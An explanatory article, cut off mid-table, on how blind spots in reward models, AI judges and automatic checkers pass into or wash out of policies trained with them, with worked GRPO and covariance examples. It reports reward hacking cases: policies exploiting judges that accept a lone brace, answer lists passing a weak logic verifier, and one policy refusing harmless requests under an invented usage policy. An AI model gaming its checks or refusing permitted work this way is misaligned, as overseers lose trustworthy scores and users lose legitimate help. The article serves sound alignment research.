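# Which supervisor blind spots pass through to the trained policy and which wash out

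## How a judge's scores shape the model it trains

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then post-train it to make its answers more correct, more helpful or safer, which requires a supervisor that can distinguish good answers from bad ones. The supervisor may be a person, a reward model (a model that gives an answer a numerical score), an AI judge with grading instructions, an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests, or a weaker model whose labels serve as training data. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

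The supervisors that score a model's answers during training make mistakes. A checker that compares strings can reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and an AI judge can approve a response that consists of a single colon. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists both cases. A blind spot is a quality of answers that the supervisor ignores, scores wrongly or rewards when it should not. Some blind spots reappear in the trained policy, sometimes enlarged, while others disappear. The reason lies in how scores change the model.

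### Reinforcement and imitation

A supervisor can shape a policy in two ways. In reinforcement, the policy writes its own answers and a judge scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In imitation, the supervisor provides the answers or labels, and training teaches a model, usually called the student, to reproduce them.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes imitation and reinforcement with one formula, in which each update is a push toward some text, multiplied by a coefficient. In imitation the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement the judge's score determines it and it can be negative. A supervisor's mistakes therefore affect the two methods differently. In imitation, the student trains toward a wrong label as often as it appears in the data, whereas in reinforcement a wrong score affects training only if the policy writes an answer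 that receives it.

Developers often use the two routes in sequence. They first train a reward model by imitation, on pairs of answers that people have compared. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Equal scores mean a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead means about 73 percent. The reward model then serves as the judge in reinforcement. A blind spot can come from the people who compared the answers or from the reward model's imperfect fit to their choices.

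### One training step with numbers

Most of the experiments on flawed judges use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers and the judge scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Take a group of eight answers, of which two are right, and a judge that awards 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". If the judge makes no mistakes, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.46 = 1.62, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.46 = −0.54. For any share q of accepted answers in a group of eight, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of an accepted answer as √(7(1 − q) / 8q). A single mistake by the judge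 changes the numbers for the whole group:

| The judge accepts | Group mean | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| both right answers | 0.25 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| both right answers and one wrong one | 0.375 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| only one of the two right answers | 0.125 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| all eight answers, or none | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row contains a false positive. The wrong answer moves from −0.54 to +1.21, so training now pushes the policy toward it as hard as toward each right answer, and the push toward each right answer falls by a quarter. The third row contains a false negative. Training discourages a right answer, though only mildly, and the push toward the other right answer grows. In the last row the policy learns nothing from the prompt, because all the answers score the same. A judge that gives every answer to a prompt one point too many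 does no harm, because only score differences within the group affect training.

The algorithm then applies the answer's advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in it. It has no information about why the judge accepted the answer, so it reinforces the reasoning, layout, tone and final figure equally. A typical run by Lyu and colleagues uses 76,800 scored answers over 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step.

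### Best-of-N selection and the KL penalty

A judge can also shape answers without changing the model. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Because this requires no training, it is an easy way to find out what a judge favors among the answers a policy already produces.

Developers often want to limit how far reinforcement changes the model, and they can do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's distribution of answers differs from the starting model's. Shapira and colleagues give the ideal result, in which the trained policy assigns each answer its starting probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reward, and β grows as the penalty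 weakens. At β = 2, if one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4. An answer with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability after training.

Best-of-N also reweights the starting model's answers toward high scores, and its distance from the starting model depends only on N. That distance is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for a similar gain. In their runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but did not improve the true quality of the answers at a given distance. A penalty can thus limit how far a policy follows a flawed judge, but it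 does not correct the judge's flaws. Many recent experiments, including those of Lyu and colleagues, leave out the penalty.

### Three kinds of blind spot

Suppose a parent asks a medical chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, and the right dose is 300 milligrams. An AI judge scores the chatbot's answers during training.

The judge may ignore the dose in an answer if its instructions mention only clarity, completeness and a friendly tone. An answer with 300 milligrams and an answer with 3,000 then receive the same score if they are equally clear, complete and friendly, so the dose contributes nothing to the advantage. The dose the trained policy gives depends on what the policy had already learned and on whether wrong doses correlate with something the judge does score.

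Alternatively, the judge may check the dose but score it incorrectly. For example, if the reference is 300 milligrams and the judge compares the numbers but ignores the units, it rejects "0.3 grams", which is the correct dose, and accepts "300 grams", which is a thousand times too much. In this case the dose does affect the advantage, usually in the right direction but sometimes in the wrong one.

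The judge may also reward something it should not, such as confident wording. "Give 3,000 milligrams, this is perfectly safe" can then score higher than "About 300 milligrams, but check the leaflet", and training consistently pushes the chatbot to sound sure of itself, whether or not the dose is right.

Real judges of medical text have gaps of this sort. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors of eight types and checked which ones AI judges noticed. MedGemma 27B, a medical language model, missed four of the nine planted tenfold overdoses. Overall, the judges were better at catching wrong doses, units and codes than at noticing that a necessary step was missing. A judge can therefore detect one quality unreliably and another hardly at all, and in practice the kinds of gap overlap. For example, a judge that ignores doses and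 gives confident text higher scores will in effect reward confidently stated overdoses.

### What it means to pass through or wash out

A blind spot passes through if the trained policy differs, on the affected quality, from a policy trained by a supervisor without the flaw. It washes out if no such difference remains at the end of training. Both policies must start from the same model and train with the same prompts, settings and number of steps. Runs with the same setup also differ by chance, so a fair comparison needs several runs with each supervisor.

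Comparing the model only before and after training, without a second policy, can mislead in both directions. Models can improve under a supervisor that teaches them nothing. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, gained 21.4 points on a set of competition problems although its rewards were random. With correct rewards it gained 29.1, so the random supervisor left it 7.7 points worse off than proper training would have, despite the improvement over the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also rewarded answers by coin toss. One checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 started at 13.5 percent on synthetic arithmetic problems and gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs. A slightly earlier checkpoint, trained on the same answers and rewards, gained 2.9, which means that much of the change came from the model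 and very little from the supervisor.

The opposite mistake is to blame the judge for a failure that any supervisor would have produced. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics with AI judges that did not have the answer key. Accuracy on new problems did not clearly improve for any pairing of model and judge, even as the judges accepted more answers. One accepted solution gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. Wang then repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 percentage points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller one, with 0.5 billion, showed no detectable gain (one run lost 0.8 points and the other gained 5.2), so there is no evidence that its judges were at fault.

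The training algorithm can also introduce biases of its own. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the original GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one, and wrong answers grow longer as a result. Someone who compared the model only before and after training might conclude that the judge favors long answers. A comparison policy trained with the same formula drifts the same way, so subtracting its change from the model's removes the drift.

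*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on arithmetic with a correct checker to models trained with flawed ones. Under some flaws, the policy improved more slowly but ended at a similar level, so those flaws wash out if training lasts long enough. Under others, the policy stalled below the level reached with the correct checker, or got worse. A policy that stalls may still be far better than the model it started from, so training can look successful if the policy is compared only with that model.

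Whether a flaw passes through to the policy also depends on what is measured. In one of these experiments, the checker rejected correct answers that contained a particular formatting mark. The policy stopped using the mark and then reached about the same accuracy as in clean training, so the flaw changed its formatting but had little lasting effect on its accuracy.

### How a flaw can wash out

A judge's errors can cancel out if they are random, meaning unrelated to the content of the answer. If a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong purely by chance, it rewards some bad answers, but it does not consistently reward any feature of them, and good answers still score higher on average. Systematic errors, which recur when the prompt or answer has a particular property, do not cancel this way.

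A student trained by imitation may not copy its supervisor's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on the labels of much weaker ones. A student could learn to reproduce its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, or it could use the labels only to identify the task and then do it with knowledge it already had. The students were more accurate than their supervisors, though usually less accurate than a strong model trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues call that model's score the strong ceiling, and here it represents the result of training with a flawless supervisor.

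A policy may also never find the flaw. Some judges that Lyu and colleagues tested accept an answer consisting only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In one run against such a judge, an ordinary policy produced such answers 5 times in 76,800 and never began to exploit them. This is the least reassuring way for a flaw to wash out, because the judge still has it. When the researchers mixed such strings into the policy's earlier fine-tuning data, several policies did learn to exploit them. The relevant quantity is exposure, which is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

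### Measuring a policy against a hidden gold standard

To tell whether a judge's flaw has passed to the policy, researchers need a measure of quality they trust more than the judge. Human ratings could serve, but they are expensive and an experiment may need a great many. Gao and colleagues found a substitute that has since become standard. In place of human judgment, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the results. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained a policy against a proxy alone, and used the gold model to score the policy's answers during training without using those scores to train it.

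The proxy's score kept rising under this treatment, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. When a policy's reward rises but its gold score stalls or falls, researchers call this reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same setup, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built from models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

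A proxy of this kind has whatever flaws its training left in it, and it can be hard to tell which of them caused the damage. Egashira and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a correct checker and adding one known flaw at a time, though this makes the flaws artificial. Lyu and colleagues keep the natural flaws of existing AI judges and use mathematics problems, where a simple program can compare the final answer with the key. The program agreed with a blind review by hand on 195 of 200 answers. The other five were correct answers that it missed because they were not in the expected format.

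No such program exists for open-ended writing, so the gold standard is another model with its own blind spots. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup cannot capture the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this gap. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, and its proxies were smaller models trained to match the gold judge's scores. Policies trained with proxies that scored answers directly showed ordinary reward hacking. When the proxies reasoned before scoring, one policy also scored highly with the gold judge, and the training looked successful until the researchers read the answers. The policy was refusing harmless requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. The researchers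 rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behavior, but the judge still scored it highly.

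## Qualities the judge does not score

Training can make a medical chatbot better or worse at giving correct doses even if its judge doesn't score them. Correct doses become more common if the answers that win on clarity and tone also tend to contain them, and less common if those answers tend to contain wrong doses.

### The covariance formula

Shapira and colleagues express this as a formula, which they developed to explain why models trained on human preferences agree with users' false beliefs. The formula holds for any quality. It starts from the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which is the starting probabilities multiplied by exp(βr) and rescaled.

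Take a single prompt, and let g be any quality with a numerical value, such as 1 for a right dose and 0 for a wrong one. Let E₀ stand for the average over the starting policy's answers to that prompt. Rescaling means dividing by Z = E₀[exp(βr)], so the average of g after training is

E₀[g · exp(βr)] / Z

The average before training is E₀[g], which equals E₀[g] · Z / Z. Subtracting it gives the change:

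(E₀[g · exp(βr)] − E₀[g] · E₀[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the quality tend to get larger weights and negative if they tend to get smaller ones. A correlation between g and the reward among the starting policy's answers is enough to move g, even if the reward does not depend on g.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the change is about β · Cov(g, r). A quality that an answer either has or lacks therefore becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it.

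Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can make a quality more common even if answers with that quality score lower on average. Suppose half of the starting answers have some quality. Of these, 99 percent score 0 and 1 percent score 5, while every answer without the quality scores 0.5. The answers with the quality average only 0.05, so weak optimization makes them slightly rarer. At β = 2, however, an answer that scores 5 has a weight of about 22,000, and the quality ends up in 99 percent of answers.

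For a quality that an answer has or lacks, training changes the share of answers that have it by exactly p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the starting share. Among the starting answers, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) for those with the quality, and m₀ is the average for the rest. If p is 0 or 1, the change is zero because the starting answers don't vary in that quality. For example, if a chatbot always or never gives the right dose for a certain medicine before training, training will not change that.

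The variation has to be among answers to the same prompt. Suppose easy questions get short answers with high scores and hard questions get long answers with low scores. Length and score are then correlated across the training data, but if all answers to any one question have the same length, the formula predicts no change in length.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives a score of 1 for confident wording and 0 for hedged wording, and ignores accuracy. At the start, 40 percent of the answers are confident. Half the confident answers are right, compared with 70 percent of the hedged ones. At β = 2, each confident answer has a weight of exp(2) = 7.39 and each hedged answer has a weight of 1.

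| | Confident | Hedged | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy within the group | 50% | 70% | 62% |
| Share × weight | 2.96 | 0.60 | Z = 3.56 |
| Share after training | 83% | 17% | 100% |
| Accuracy after training | 50% | 70% | 53% |

Accuracy falls from 62 to about 53 percent because the policy gives more of the kinds of answers that were already less accurate. No kind of answer has become less accurate. In the formula, Cov(g, exp(2r)) is −0.307, and dividing by 3.56 gives the same change, −0.086. The approximation for weak optimization gives 2 × (−0.048) = −0.096, which slightly overstates the drop. Stronger optimization cannot push accuracy below 50 percent here, because at 50 percent every answer is already confident.

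If confident and hedged answers had both been right 62 percent of the time, accuracy would have stayed at 62 percent, even though the share of confident answers would still have doubled. If 70 percent of the confident answers and 50 percent of the hedged ones had been right, accuracy would have risen from 58 to about 67 percent. The judge does not score accuracy in any of the three cases.

Best-of-N selection has a similar formula. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer beats N − 1 others with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N answers can win, so the change in g is N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)). This assumes that no two answers tie. Many do in the example, but the result can be calculated directly if the judge breaks ties at random. The user gets a hedged answer only when all N are hedged, which has probability 0.6^N. With N = 4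 that is 13 percent, and accuracy is again about 53 percent, so choosing the best of four answers does about as much damage here as training at β = 2.

### Testing the formula in training

Real training takes many small steps instead of jumping to an ideal optimum, and a version of the formula applies to each step. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the change in a quality's average over one step equals the covariance between that quality and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes under natural selection. A trait can spread because it occurs together with whatever helps animals reproduce, and Soubki and colleagues call an unscored quality that spreads this way a hitchhiker.

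Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint ("Another person suggested D"), and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Between runs, they varied how often the hints were right, from 10 to 90 percent. They tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how far the hints shifted the models' choices.

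Models trained with hints that were right at least half of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or there were no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect at the end of training. The covariance account predicts this result because, with four options, a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess, so following it earns no extra reward, whereas following a hint that is right half of the time does. Soubki and colleagues also report that the Price equation matched the measured changes to within 0.033, but the equation is true by algebra for any quality that depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the close match mainly confirms that the sampling was accurate.

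In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 20 steps and tracked 15 internal features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activity. At the start, five features correlated positively with reward, five correlated negatively, and five had almost no correlation. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of this change happened by the fifth step, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The uncorrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall, with some temporary swings.

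The Price equation accounts for a step only after it has happened. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used covariances to make predictions. They made eight altered copies of a reward model, each of which gave higher or lower scores than the original for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources. Before training, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in score. They did this for six starting policies, then trained each one for 200 steps against each altered copy and compared the results with training against an unaltered copy.

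The researchers excluded two of the altered copies, as their plan required, because answers grew until many hit the length limit. For the other six copies, 20 forecasts had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 were correct about the direction. The covariances explained 82 percent of the variation in how much headers, lists and length changed.

Length is the most informative case because none of the alterations targeted it. Longer answers tended to contain more headers, so raising the reward for headers in effect raised the reward for length. A forecast based only on the altered rewards explained 7 percent of the change in length, while the covariance forecast explained 84 percent.

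### Where the formula stops working

In the same experiments, the policies had moved less than a quarter as far after 200 steps as the ideal optimum implies. In longer runs, the change leveled off at about half of the ideal. The formula therefore predicted the direction of a change much better than its full size.

The covariance also depends on the policy, so it can change as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues used it to predict how the altered reward models would rank by their effect on the gap between the reward and a gold standard made of two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted and actual rankings had a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the actual ranking had largely reversed, and the correlation was −0.77. In a follow-up experiment, they cut the reward for formatting and measured the covariance again after 400 steps. It had doubled in one setting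 and changed sign in another. When they replaced the reward model with three better-trained ones, however, the early ranking held to the end.

A third limit comes from treating each prompt separately. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one question changes its answers to others. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a case in which this effect overrode the covariance. Their models judged whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, while answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed.

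A correct program has no such input, so "buggy" never earns a reward and the scores favor "correct". Yet when the researchers made the expected reward for trying to find a bug three times the reward for "correct", the two models they tested recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs, because training on the buggy programs had made them more likely to answer "buggy" for every program. When the expected reward was only twice as high, both models recognized correct programs about as often as before training. The researchers had calculated that the problem would begin at a ratio of about 2.2, based on their measurements of how strongly an update on one kind of program affects the other.

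The spillover also worked in the opposite direction. When finding bugs earned only slightly more reward, training on correct programs at first made the models more likely to call buggy programs correct too, and they almost stopped reporting bugs before they recovered. This initial drop did not occur in one run without the correct programs.

### Rules that only fit the examples

The most direct evidence on unscored qualities comes from experiments that train the same model twice, with and without the missing check. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this with logic puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each listed train. It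 does not test whether the rule is general, so a model can also pass by listing the answers ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound").

The researchers built a stricter checker that renames all the trains and cars before applying the rule. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open reasoning model, one with each checker, for about 500 steps. They scored both copies with both checkers.

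With the usual checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The usual score then kept rising while the strict score stayed level, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The two runs differed only in the checker, so the blind spot passed through to the trained policy. There was only one run with each checker, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be ordinary variation between runs.

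Helff and colleagues also looked for such lists in the answers of existing models. GPT-5 nano listed names on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort on 59, and GPT-5 on one. Some lists looked like rules, for example "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". The models not known to have had reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, including GPT-4o and the Ministral models, never used the shortcut. Some models with such training never used it either. OLMo-3 32B produced no lists, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, produced 13 in 1,000 puzzles. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the models differ in many ways and OpenAI has not published how it trained its own.

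Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The covariance formula offers an explanation. On an easy puzzle, a real rule passes about as often as a list, so the scores do not favor either. On a hard puzzle, most attempts at a real rule fail but a list still passes, so generality and reward are negatively correlated. On this account, an unscored quality is most at risk on tasks where it is hardest to achieve.

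### Readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and readers may want to check those steps, but a reward for the final answer does not score them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested a checker that looked only at outcomes, in a setting where the researchers knew the true reason for every decision. When choosing between faithful and unfaithful explanations, the checker was wrong 50.4 percent of the time, no better than chance.

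In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the final answer. They tested how two qualities of the model's written reasoning changed during training. Sufficiency is how often another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together. Causal importance is how much the trained model's own answer changes when the researchers cut its reasoning short.

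Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance fell on 19. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model had more or less settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Accuracy could still improve, as in a matrix-manipulation task where the written steps shrank to a vague plan but the model answered correctly more often.

Both qualities reliably improved on the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In a geometry task, training led the model to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection, which a reader can check. A plausible reason the tasks differed is that only some require working. When the model can reach the right answer only by calculating, responses with clear steps also tend to earn more reward. Yu and colleagues found support for this when they trained the model to answer without reasoning. Accuracy was about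 as good, or better, on the tasks where reasoning had ended up both unimportant and insufficient.

The starting policy also mattered, since tasks with clear reasoning before training tended to have clear reasoning afterwards (rank correlation 0.62 for sufficiency and 0.40 for causal importance). A small amount of imitation training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, and accuracy stayed the same. This last result matters most here because it shows that a judge that scored the reasoning would have produced a different policy.

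The figures depend on how the researchers define readability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning to detect bad answers, others whether a person can follow it, and others whether an AI judge finds meaningless text in it. Reasoning could improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. Length is a separate quality, and it can improve without any reward for brevity. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a study in which a second stage of reinforcement learning shortened models' derivations without reducing accuracy.

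### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores stated confidence, so "Paris, 60 percent sure" and "Paris, 99 percent sure" earn the same. The reward also encourages guessing, because a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "not sure" earns nothing.

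*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary training with a binary correctness reward makes calibration worse. The covariance formula suggests one possible cause. In a reasonably calibrated model, confident answers are right more often than tentative ones, so rewarding right answers also makes confident wording more common. The model may then use confident wording on new questions even if its gains in accuracy don't carry over to them.

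The researchers fixed the problem by adding a penalty to the reward, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a model is right with probability p and states confidence q, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. A model that is right 60 percent of the time has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it says 60 percent and 0.40 if it says 100 percent. The combined reward still favors accuracy, because the expected reward with honest confidence is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Training with the combined reward improved calibration, whereas training with the ordinary reward had damaged it.

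### Saying "I don't know"

A reward for correct answers gives 0 to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. But only an attempt can earn more than 0, so the covariance between abstaining and reward is negative whenever some attempts are right.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) measured the effect on four open models. The researchers trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems and told them with every question to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. They tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a key number missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent after. The other three models declined 1 percent or less after training.

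The training data in these runs contained no deliberately unanswerable questions. The models learned on ordinary problems that attempting an answer earns reward, and they then also tried to answer questions that had no correct answer. This is another case where training on some prompts changed the answers to others.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Three of the four models now declined 79 to 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, declined only 4 percent and needed about 30 percent unanswerable training data to learn the behavior. The two general-purpose Qwen models also declined at least 94 percent of unanswerable factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. Performance on ordinary questions fell modestly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,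 for instance, dropped from 90 to 85 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 57 to 50 percent on one set of competition problems. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the scoring, because the researchers also changed the questions.

Rewarding "I don't know" on every question creates the opposite risk. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this with a small model that was right on about 70 percent of the grade-school problems it answered. When the reward for abstaining sufficiently exceeded the expected reward for an attempt, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems. A judge that scores abstention therefore has to identify which questions are unanswerable or set the reward carefully.

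### Diversity

Many problems have several right solutions, and a reward for correctness does not distinguish between them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the training objective as unaffected by how probability is spread among correct answers. At the ideal optimum, training would preserve the relative shares of the correct solutions. Suppose 30 percent of the starting answers use one correct method, 10 percent use another, and 60 percent are wrong. At β = 2 the shares become 62, 21 and 17 percent, so the first method is still three times as common as the second.

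Ordinary training steps change this ratio. In the simplified policy that Soubki and colleagues simulated, a step raises an answer's log-probability, relative to the other answers, in proportion to the total advantage of its samples. A method that appears three times as often therefore gets about three times the increase, even though each sample earns the same reward. Its lead grows with every step, and the rarer method can disappear without ever receiving a lower score.

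A common way to measure this loss is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large k also depends on how many different approaches the model tries. According to *What Outcome RL Buys*, earlier studies found that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but that the starting model does better at large k. In one of them, Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and found that at most 1 percent of the problems were solvable only by the trained model.

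*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes much of the decline to training for too long. In its experiments, accuracy on new problems largely leveled off after the first few passes through the data, and further training mostly reduced pass@k at large k. The paper also cautions that a falling pass@k doesn't prove the model has learned nothing new, since losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others.

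Models can lose output diversity before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two models from a common starting point through imitation training and then reinforcement learning. The starting model scored 0.32 on a measure of how much answers vary in meaning, and the two finished models scored 0.12 and 0.11. The "Think" model, which writes out long reasoning, reached its lowest level before reinforcement learning began, while the "Instruct" model kept losing diversity during it. The variety of wording stayed the same or increased in both models, so a count of distinct phrases would not have shown the loss.

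Diversity also falls on questions where the reward provides no signal. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that a model tried on problems it had not yet solved. Every answer to such a problem earns 0, so the model learns nothing from it. The model still tried fewer different answers than the starting model did, and the drop was larger than on questions in general. Training on the problems it could solve made it less likely to find a solution to the others.

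## Random scoring errors

Random errors tend to cancel out. When a judge checks whether answers are correct, its errors are random if every right answer is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, regardless of the question or wording.

Suppose a judge randomly accepts 20 percent of wrong answers, whether or not they contain bullet points. After 10 wrong answers with bullets and 10 without, the two acceptance rates will typically differ by about 18 percentage points, but after 1,000 of each they will typically differ by less than 2. A training run scores tens of thousands of answers, so accidental rewards and penalties for bullets largely cancel out.

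### How much of the signal remains

Let r* be an answer's true score, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let ρ⁺ be the false positive rate, the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the false negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. A wrong answer then scores ρ⁺ on average, and a right one scores 1 − ρ⁻. One expression covers both:

average score = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

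If a share a of the answers to a prompt are right, the group's average is about ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) a. Subtracting it removes ρ⁺ and leaves

(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)(r* − a)

With a perfect judge, the result would be r* − a. Random errors therefore multiply the training signal by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

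For example, a judge that errs 20 percent of the time in each direction has J = 0.6. If the policy gets a prompt right 25 percent of the time, right answers score 0.8 on average, wrong ones 0.2, and all answers together 0.35. Right answers are then 0.45 above the average instead of 0.75, and wrong ones are 0.15 below it instead of 0.25. Both gaps are 60 percent of what they would be with an error-free judge.

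GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. In a large group, the standard deviation rises from 0.43 to 0.48, and a right answer's average advantage falls from 1.73 to 0.94, or 54 percent of normal. The signal weakens least when the policy is right half the time, where 60 percent remains, and most on questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. At 95 percent accuracy, the standard deviation is 0.42 instead of the 0.22 that a perfect judge would give, and only 31 percent of the normal signal remains.

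### Positive, zero and negative J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this weakened signal leads. In their simplest case, a policy gives either a right or a wrong answer to a question, and the probability w of the wrong one changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and if it is negative, they take over. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. The amount of noise affects only the speed, which the researchers call "rate, not fate". At J = 0.5, they estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps. The result assumes that the policy sometimes gives the right answer at the start and that training has no KL penalty.

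They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test verdicts on individual answers. The model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs after two passes through the data.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
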